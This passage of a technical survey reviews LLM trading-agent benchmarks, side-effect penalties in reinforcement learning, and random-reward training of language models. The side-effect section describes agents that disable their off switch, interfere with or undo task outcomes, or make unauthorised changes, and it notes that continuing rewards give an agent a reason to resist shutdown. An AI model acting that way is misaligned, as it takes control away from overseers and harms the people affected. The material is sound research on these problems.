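| Wang | 2020, 2022 and January–November 2026 | S&P 500 fund, +17.2%, −18.6% and +12.1% | 91 runs of six models, no significant alpha |

In LiveTradeBench, all 21 models made money on US stocks, but anyone who held those stocks might have too, so the returns mean little without a comparison. The models also kept different amounts of cash, with one persistently above 20% and another nearly always below 10%, so part of the ranking may reflect how much each model invested. Yu and colleagues argue that the agents weren't guessing, because acting on old decisions generally made results worse. However, a two-day delay improved stock returns by 0.03%.

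In StockBench, 8 of the 13 models had higher returns than buy-and-hold, although the abstract says that most models struggle to beat it. The margins were small. Kimi-K2 beat buy-and-hold by 1.5 percentage points, but its return had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three runs. In separate tests, every agent trailed the passive portfolio in a downturn and beat it in an upturn, as a portfolio with a beta above 1 would. Yet in the main test, every agent had a smaller maximum loss than the passive portfolio, which suggests lower market exposure, perhaps because the agents started in cash. Estimates of beta would help settle this, but the benchmark measures only return, maximum loss and a ratio of return to downside risk.

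FINSABER estimates alpha and beta for the two language-model agents it tests, FinMem and FinAgent. Their betas were between 0.20 and 0.76, and none of their alphas was statistically significant. Low market exposure explains why the agents lagged in strong years, but they also had worse Sharpe ratios than buy-and-hold in bear markets (−0.97 and −0.38, compared with −0.28). The short tests that made such agents look good were also unreliable. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla over six months in which the stock fell 20%. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran that test with two newer models, FinMem gained 20% and 5%.

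Wang's test separates the parts of the return most carefully. In the median run, exposure to the market and the other factors accounted for 78% of the return. The test also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where chance would give the 50th. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. The choice of index also affects how skilled an agent appears. In 2020, equal holdings of the benchmark's 56 stocks returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund, because the list consists of companies that are large today. An unskilled agent trading from that list would have appeared to beat the market by 23 points.

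A lack of significant alpha is weak evidence that alpha is zero. If an agent adds 5% a year and the part of its return that the factors don't explain has a volatility of 10%, it takes about 16 years of returns to reach the usual threshold for significance. Wang's models were also small or mid-size. But *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with ten frontier models on Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found no ability to predict price direction in two fleets of deployed agents, one of which managed real money for 3,505 user-funded accounts.

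*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated-money account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. Market exposure alone would explain this gain only if the account had a beta of about 2.4. However, the system picks stocks by momentum, and the returns of such stocks share a common factor separate from the market. The account also had a larger maximum loss than the fund. The system ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence about language models.

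### Returns from memory

Adjusting for beta doesn't correct for information about the test period in a model's training data. If the model has memorized which stocks rose, it will pick them, and the resulting returns will look like alpha.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two half-year periods with nearly the same market return, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. The two periods may have differed in other ways, but one model's answers to direct questions also suggest that it remembered past stock moves. Wang asked the model, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for windows after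 its training data ended.

Backtests, which simulate trading on historical data, can also give an agent information from the future. Many match news to prices by date, so an agent trading at the 4 p.m. close can read a headline published at 4:05. On Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule for trading on company announcements earned 0.32% per trade with this error and lost 0.07% without it.

FINSABER's test years overlap with the models' training data. This leakage should improve the agents' results, which makes their poor performance more convincing. The same applies to Wang's results for 2020 and 2022.

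### When the investor wants the market

Someone saving for retirement may want the market's return and not care whether it counts as skill. Over the rising year, agent A would have made her more money than agent B. A reward that excludes all returns from market exposure would give her agent no reason to provide that exposure.

But if she can set her exposure separately, she should still prefer B. With its idle cash in an index fund, B would have returned 12% in the rising market and −8% in the falling one, compared with 10% and −10% for A. Alpha is the right measure for an agent she can combine with a cheap index fund. Language-model agents seem well suited to having their exposure set separately. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, one model's share in stocks fell by 30.3 points and its maximum loss by 9.4 points.

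A customer who hands all her savings to one agent can't make that correction, so the agent's reward should include the market's return and a penalty for risk based on how much she can afford to lose. The training data then need to resemble the markets she will face. Neagu and colleagues chose among their Bitcoin agents using a period when the price rose 289%, which favoured agents that stayed invested, and then tested them on a period when it fell by a third.

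## Side-effect penalties

A designer who trains a robot to carry a box across a room can reward it for delivering the box, but can't list everything it should avoid breaking on the way. Some researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changes the world more than the task requires. The penalty deliberately changes the agent's goal, as does the adjustment for a trading agent's market exposure. It is hard to decide which changes to attribute to the agent, because weather, machines and people also change the world.

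Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent walks around a vase on the shortest route, because breaking it would save only a little time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

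### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This works if the agent is the only source of change. To show how it fails otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, and the agent is penalized for the difference. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

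The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent rescues it, and the agent earns a reward for the rescue. The intact vase then counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every remaining step. The agent therefore scores higher if it collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Undoing an earlier effect to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting, and here it destroys the result the task was meant to achieve.

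*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so there is no further penalty to avoid. The weakness is that this baseline treats harm already on its way as the default, so an agent gains nothing by preventing damage that its own earlier action set in motion.

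### Measuring the change

One measure of deviation, unreachability, depends on how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x}\max\big(\rho(s';x)-\rho(s;x),\,0\big).$$

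In a world without randomness, $\rho(s;x)$ is $\gamma^N$ if the agent needs $N$ steps to get from $s$ to $x$, and zero if it can't get there. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states.

The penalty is larger for greater damage, but by less than one might expect. Suppose the states of a world differ only in which of 100 vases are intact, and $\gamma$ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half the states unreachable and gives a penalty of 0.5, while breaking all 100 gives a penalty of just under 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future work could give some states more weight than others, which might help.

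Turner and colleagues use attainable utility, which replaces the reachability of states with the rewards the agent could still earn on a set of other goals.

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three measures with each baseline. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. The table gives the results for versions with $\gamma$ below 1.

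| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Fail (one version mixed) | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
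| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only by accident. The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is constant and has no effect. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, relative reachability also passes the vase test under the inaction baseline, because the agent can reverse the rescue and so receives no penalty for it.

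An agent with no penalty scored 0.80 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, so the penalty caused most of the failures there. Interference and offsetting don't reduce the agent's task reward in these worlds, so even a weak penalty can produce them. The passing results also benefited from tuning, because the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best by the designer's true criterion. A designer facing unforeseen side effects wouldn't have that criterion.

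### Why this baseline changes the goal

Nothing the agent does affects the starting state or the inaction baseline. In a policy gradient, subtracting a quantity with that property leaves the goal unchanged. But here the baseline is inside a measure of distance. Suppose an agent chooses a number $x$ and pays the squared distance from a baseline $b$:

$$-(x-b)^2 = -x^2 + 2bx - b^2.$$

The last term is the same for every choice, so it doesn't affect which choice is best. The middle term multiplies the baseline by the agent's choice, just as the market's return multiplied a trading agent's exposure. Changing $b$ from 3 to 5 therefore moves the best $x$ from 3 to 5.

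In relative reachability, the maximum has a similar effect. Without it, the baseline would be a separate term, so the starting-state and inaction baselines would lead to the same best policy. The agent would get more reward for keeping more states within reach, including those that still contain the customer's sushi.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tested nearly this case in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They rewarded an agent for its ability to complete possible future tasks, and it took the sushi in every episode. They then capped the reward for each future task at what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and the interference stopped. When a neural network estimated the reward, the cap reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 instances per episode. In the other test worlds, the number of side effects was the same with and without the cap.

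An algorithm that trains on a penalised reward can still use a critic to reduce noise, which affects how fast the agent learns. The baseline state affects what the agent learns to do.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues start from the observation that breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder. If an agent preserves its ability to pursue many different goals, it will probably also preserve the things its designers forgot to mention. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses the reward

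$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$. Each difference resembles a difference reward for a team member whose default is to do nothing, but the absolute value makes any change costly, including an improvement.

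The penalty uses an absolute value to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply.

The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the world where a crate could get stuck in a corner. That world was one of five tests, and the table shows which ones each version failed. In the other four, the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, returning a rescued vase to its conveyor belt, or blocking a moving pallet.

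| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| AUP | None |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP penalising only decreases | Off switch |
| AUP without a model of the world | Off switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |

These worlds have only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0*, the 2019 paper that introduced the game, had said that AUP needed more research before it could handle such worlds. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and its side effects were damage to green patterns, which did not affect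 its reward. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, derived from a network that compressed the agent's view into one number, and compared AUP with PPO without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward relative to PPO | AUP's side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
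| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three tasks without random changes, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, they usually earned no reward, as one might expect when the baseline is the starting state and the world changes on its own.

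The researchers tested the agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in, so the results don't show how well the behaviour transfers. The agents became more cautious when the final $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values.

### Delayed effects

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is never penalized for dropping a vase from a high-rise, because the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates doing nothing for several further steps from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compares the results.

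In the off-switch test, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately looks almost the same as waiting one step, because the agent could still disable it on the next. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty before scaling is 1 when disabling is compared with waiting one step, but would be 250 if it were compared with an actual shutdown. Model-free AUP failed the test because it couldn't run rollouts.

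Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. Under AUP, which uses the absolute value of changes, closing the door would add a second penalty of about the same size because it changes the default outcome.

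Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, which does give the agent a reason to close the door. To prevent offsetting, they would give the task reward in every state where the task's result still holds, such as the vase being intact, instead of giving it once for the rescue.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other damage to stay in those states. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off, and many tasks have no finished state. They conclude that no existing baseline allows an agent to close the door while stopping it from returning the vase. They suggest using a causal graph of the task, so that the agent could undo the effects of its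 intermediate steps but not the consequences of reaching the goal.

*Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, discusses another baseline, in which the agent stops acting from now on. It finds that if the comparison covers a fixed period, offsetting can return within that period, and the penalty can miss effects delayed until after it.

### Knowing what would have happened

The inaction and stepwise baselines both need an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had not acted. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues got this estimate from a perfect model of the world. In 2020 they got it from the agent's own experience of doing nothing, which worked about as well in small grid worlds.

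Randomness makes the estimate harder. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those days and avoid breaking the vase on the others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the results of its actions with what would otherwise have happened on the same day, given the same random events. Shared random numbers for search agents use the same principle, but the researchers say it is unclear how to apply it outside a simulator.

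Even if the agent's run and the baseline share the same luck, the comparison fails in a chaotic world, where any movement eventually changes the weather. Every action then looks like a huge deviation, and the agent learns to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual sequences of events. But if the comparison covers only the vase, an agent that stopped the visitor from breaking it on 10% of days, and then broke it itself equally often, would seem to have changed nothing.

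### When doing nothing is harmful

A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Stepwise inaction therefore compares each of the agent's actions with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but an agent already in control of a car is responsible for what happens when it stops steering. A default such as "follow the road" would work better, though someone has to define it for each task.

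A good baseline also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixes this.

Choosing $\lambda$ is a separate problem. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

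### Work since 2025

The stepwise baseline is still in use, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a default such as deferring to a person. Their system also adjusts $\lambda$ during use:

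$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after an action, $\alpha$ is the acceptable average and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. They prove that average harm settles at or below the target, provided that a cautious enough agent eventually stops causing harm. A large $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the default every time, so the guarantee is only as good as the default and wouldn't help the driver.

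Language-model agents trained on penalties may still learn to do nothing. In the *RLVP* (2026) experiments, training with a penalty but no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

Several new benchmarks measure side effects without a general baseline. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents finish a job by disrupting other useful work on the same machine, and *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) pairs each task with a program that checks for a specific harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the changes an agent makes in simulated office work with a list of changes the user authorised. On 115 tasks, instructing three models to follow a confirmation policy reduced the paper's measure of unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but lowered the models' task scores by 13–17 points.

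Such a list needs no model of what would have happened, and it still works when the world is changing. But someone has to write one for every task, and side-effect penalties were supposed to save that work. In a blind check of the benchmark, three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's verdict on 72 of them. They reached no majority on some others.

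## Random rewards

The methods in the earlier sections all change the reward or the advantage, so they can't remove the improvement during training that doesn't depend on the reward. That improvement can be large. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths questions with rewards decided by a coin flip, and its score on a well-known test rose nearly three quarters as much as it did with correct rewards.

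### Rewards without information

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and GRPO updated it eight times on those answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows its gain after 300 steps with each of five rewards.

| Reward | Which answers earned 1 instead of 0 | Gain in points |
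|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong answer the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with a final answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Unlike the random reward, the incorrect reward carries some information. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong labels are close to the true answer, and that a model can match a label only if it states its answer in a readable form.

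Accuracy also eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 questions in a step has any rewarded answer, so a typical step reinforces a single arbitrary answer. With no chance of a reward, all advantages are zero and the model doesn't change.

The effect of random rewards depended on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps. OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data, improved significantly only with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

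### Why random rewards should do nothing

If the reward $R$ is independent of the answer, the average update before clipping is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = \mathbb{E}[R-b]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] = 0.$$

The second factor is zero for the same reason that an action-independent baseline adds no bias. The result holds for any such baseline, and also for GRPO's group mean and standard deviation, because here they depend only on coin flips. Even when most of the rewarded answers are right, random rewards do not favour right answers on average, because most of the penalised answers are right too.

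A model can wander far over hundreds of steps even if its average update is zero, because each update still moves it in some direction. This can also change its average behaviour. Suppose a model has a habit 65% of the time, and its logit moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. The habit's frequency becomes 83% or 41%, which averages 62%. In this simple case, wandering slightly weakens a common habit, so it can't explain a consistent push towards one.

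### Clipping and existing habits

Clipping can provide such a push. GRPO uses each batch of answers for several updates and, like PPO, stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has moved more than 20% in the direction set by the advantage. The table shows the effect of clipping when the advantages are random.

| Change in the token's probability | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average push |
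|---|---|---|---|
| Up by more than 20% | Ignored | Counted | Down |
| Within 20% | Counted | Counted | None |
| Down by more than 20% | Counted | Ignored | Up |

Clipping therefore pulls probabilities back when they stray too far, but common tokens have more room to rise. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can reach that limit, so clipping never pushes the token down. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping pushes it back once it rises by more than 0.004. Over many updates, this may make the model's most common behaviors even more common.

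One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its working, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards that changed this habit, 58.3% of the gain in accuracy came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

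The habit of writing code seems to improve the score by itself. When the untrained model had to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, already wrote code in 98% of its answers but did much better without it. Clipping can strengthen habits in any model, but the test score improves only if those habits help the model answer correctly.

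The evidence that clipping causes the change is less convincing. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. Two of them changed the batch sizes so that the algorithm updated the model only once per batch. This meant an eighth as many updates, which could explain the lack of progress. The third switched clipping off in the code, and the results then varied so much between random seeds that some runs still reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of the paper, but presented clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

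By then, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite result with the same main settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The team also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and concluded that clipping provides no useful signal.

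That calculation compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part points in random directions, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would grow in direct proportion to the number of updates. Even at one seventeenth the size, it would match the unclipped part after about 300 updates, and 300 steps contain 2,400 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence against the clipping explanation.

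Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable under random rewards, but they found that accuracy can improve whether answers become more or less predictable.

### Memorised test questions

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

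| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. They propose clipping as the mechanism, since memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens.

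The results on the two sets of problems from AIME, an American school math competition, fit this explanation, though each set has only 30 problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

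As a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and held back 300. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, eventually above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on problems with five operations and even smaller ones on problems with ten. Rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance quickly.

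However, besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in asking for long decimals that are hard to calculate without running code, so writing code that never runs may help less. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it can't show that memory is the reason.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memory inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. As training on incorrect rewards progressed, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of question and answer became less so. Both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo. The researchers also copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18–20. They could raise or lower performance on contaminated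 problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

The weak point in Yan and colleagues' study is how they chose the problems. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could also have solved such questions by switching to a better method. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two main contaminated tests because its scores changed so much, yet Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its problems. Either the completion test misses some kinds of memory, or much of that gain has another cause. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They think the model may simply have learned to lay out its solutions better.

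### The strength of the starting model

A third explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates became so large that training collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though its training data may have contained the test. When the researchers used harder competition problems for training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while the stronger QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama improved.

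These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen-Math, but they don't rule out contamination. According to the paper, both the original Llama and the distilled version's teacher model show contamination on MATH-500.

The paper's theory also fails to explain why accuracy should rise. It measures how much credit right answers lose when coin flips replace correct rewards. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, they would together get a centred advantage of $n(G-n)/G$ from correct rewards. The average loss is exactly the same amount, so right answers get no net credit on average, however strong the model is. What varies is the noise around that zero, whose variance is

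$$\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

With 16 answers, the variance is 1 if 8 are right and 0.23 if 15 are right. This helps explain why strong models have steadier training curves. But the variance is also 0.23 if only one answer is right, so by this formula, a very weak model's training should be just as steady.

### A test of latent ability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random-reward training as a measuring tool. If a model improves at a task when its rewards contain no information about the right answers, it must already have been close to having that ability. They define a model's reachability as what it can attain under a fixed training method and budget.

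They took saved versions (checkpoints) of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and trained each on generated arithmetic word problems. Early checkpoints hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only a little with random ones. From mid-training onward, when OLMo's developers switched from mostly web text to a selected, more task-focused mixture, some runs with random rewards produced large gains. Checkpoints with the same starting score could also improve by very different amounts. Two that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

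Mao and colleagues tested the idea that only the quality of the model's current answers matters. They took one checkpoint from the end of the web-text stage and another from just after mid-training began. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
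|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from each set of answers. Answer quality can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same answers. Contamination is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because the test problems were generated for the study.

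The run that reached 80.0% was an outlier. It gained 66.5 points, while the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The later checkpoint's gains from its own answers were spread across more runs. Reachability is an average over runs, but the paper's most striking figures come from the best runs and overstate what a typical run achieves.

In another experiment, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training may therefore strengthen a general way of answering maths questions, even without real questions.

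This conflicts with the original finding that OLMo and Llama gain nothing from random rewards. The studies used different tests, and Mao and colleagues did dozens of runs per condition, which made them more likely to see a rare large gain. The results on the smaller Qwen model also conflict, since Shao and colleagues eventually saw it improve. No single explanation fits all the experiments. Most plausibly, random-reward training can bring out something the model nearly does already, which may be a memorised answer, a useful method or a readable format. It is still unclear whether this requires clipping.

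### Understated starting scores

The measured gain from training also depends on the untrained model's score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several reinforcement learning papers, including the one on random rewards, for understating what the untrained model could do. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained model that has a few worked examples in its prompt, since these are easy to add.

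Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training is especially sensitive to the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training disappeared without the template, because training had mostly taught the model to handle it.

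Starting scores also differ between papers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, starts at 41.6% on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports one study in which a model of the same name starts at 4.82% on the same test and reaches 75.85% with correct rewards. On its own, that study would suggest that training added 71 points, but the model could apparently have gained about 37 of them without training.

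The same survey describes a theory in which reward errors multiply the speed of learning by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, the same factor as for noisy reward models. A coin flip makes each error half the time, so the factor is zero and the theory predicts no learning. But if a study understates the model's starting score, even a model that only learns the expected format will seem to contradict the theory.

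### Control runs

No choice of baseline fixes this measurement problem, because the shared improvement comes from the updates themselves. Researchers have to measure that improvement in a separate run and subtract it from the final score. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) recommends control runs like this, as well as tests on several model families.

A control run should differ from the main run only in its reward. Both should use the same starting model, questions, prompts, number of answers, learning rate, steps and clipping. They should also make the same number of updates per batch, because clipping has no effect on the first update. Researchers should choose the stopping point in advance, since picking the checkpoint with the best test score favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

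Coin flips are the simplest uninformative reward, but they don't match the size of the updates that correct rewards produce. If all 16 answers to an easy question earn a correct reward of 1, GRPO makes no update, but a fair coin would almost always reward some of those answers and not others, which produces an update. Shuffling the correct rewards among the answers to each question avoids this mismatch. It keeps the number of rewarded answers the same but removes any link between reward and quality, so the average unclipped update is still zero.

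Both the random-reward control and the main training need several runs, with the average and spread reported for each. In the experiment where one run out of 16 gained 66.5 points, a researcher who saw only that run would conclude that random rewards work extremely well, but one who saw almost any other run would conclude that they do nothing. Researchers also need a second control, the untrained model with the best prompt they can find, to avoid underestimating the model's starting performance.

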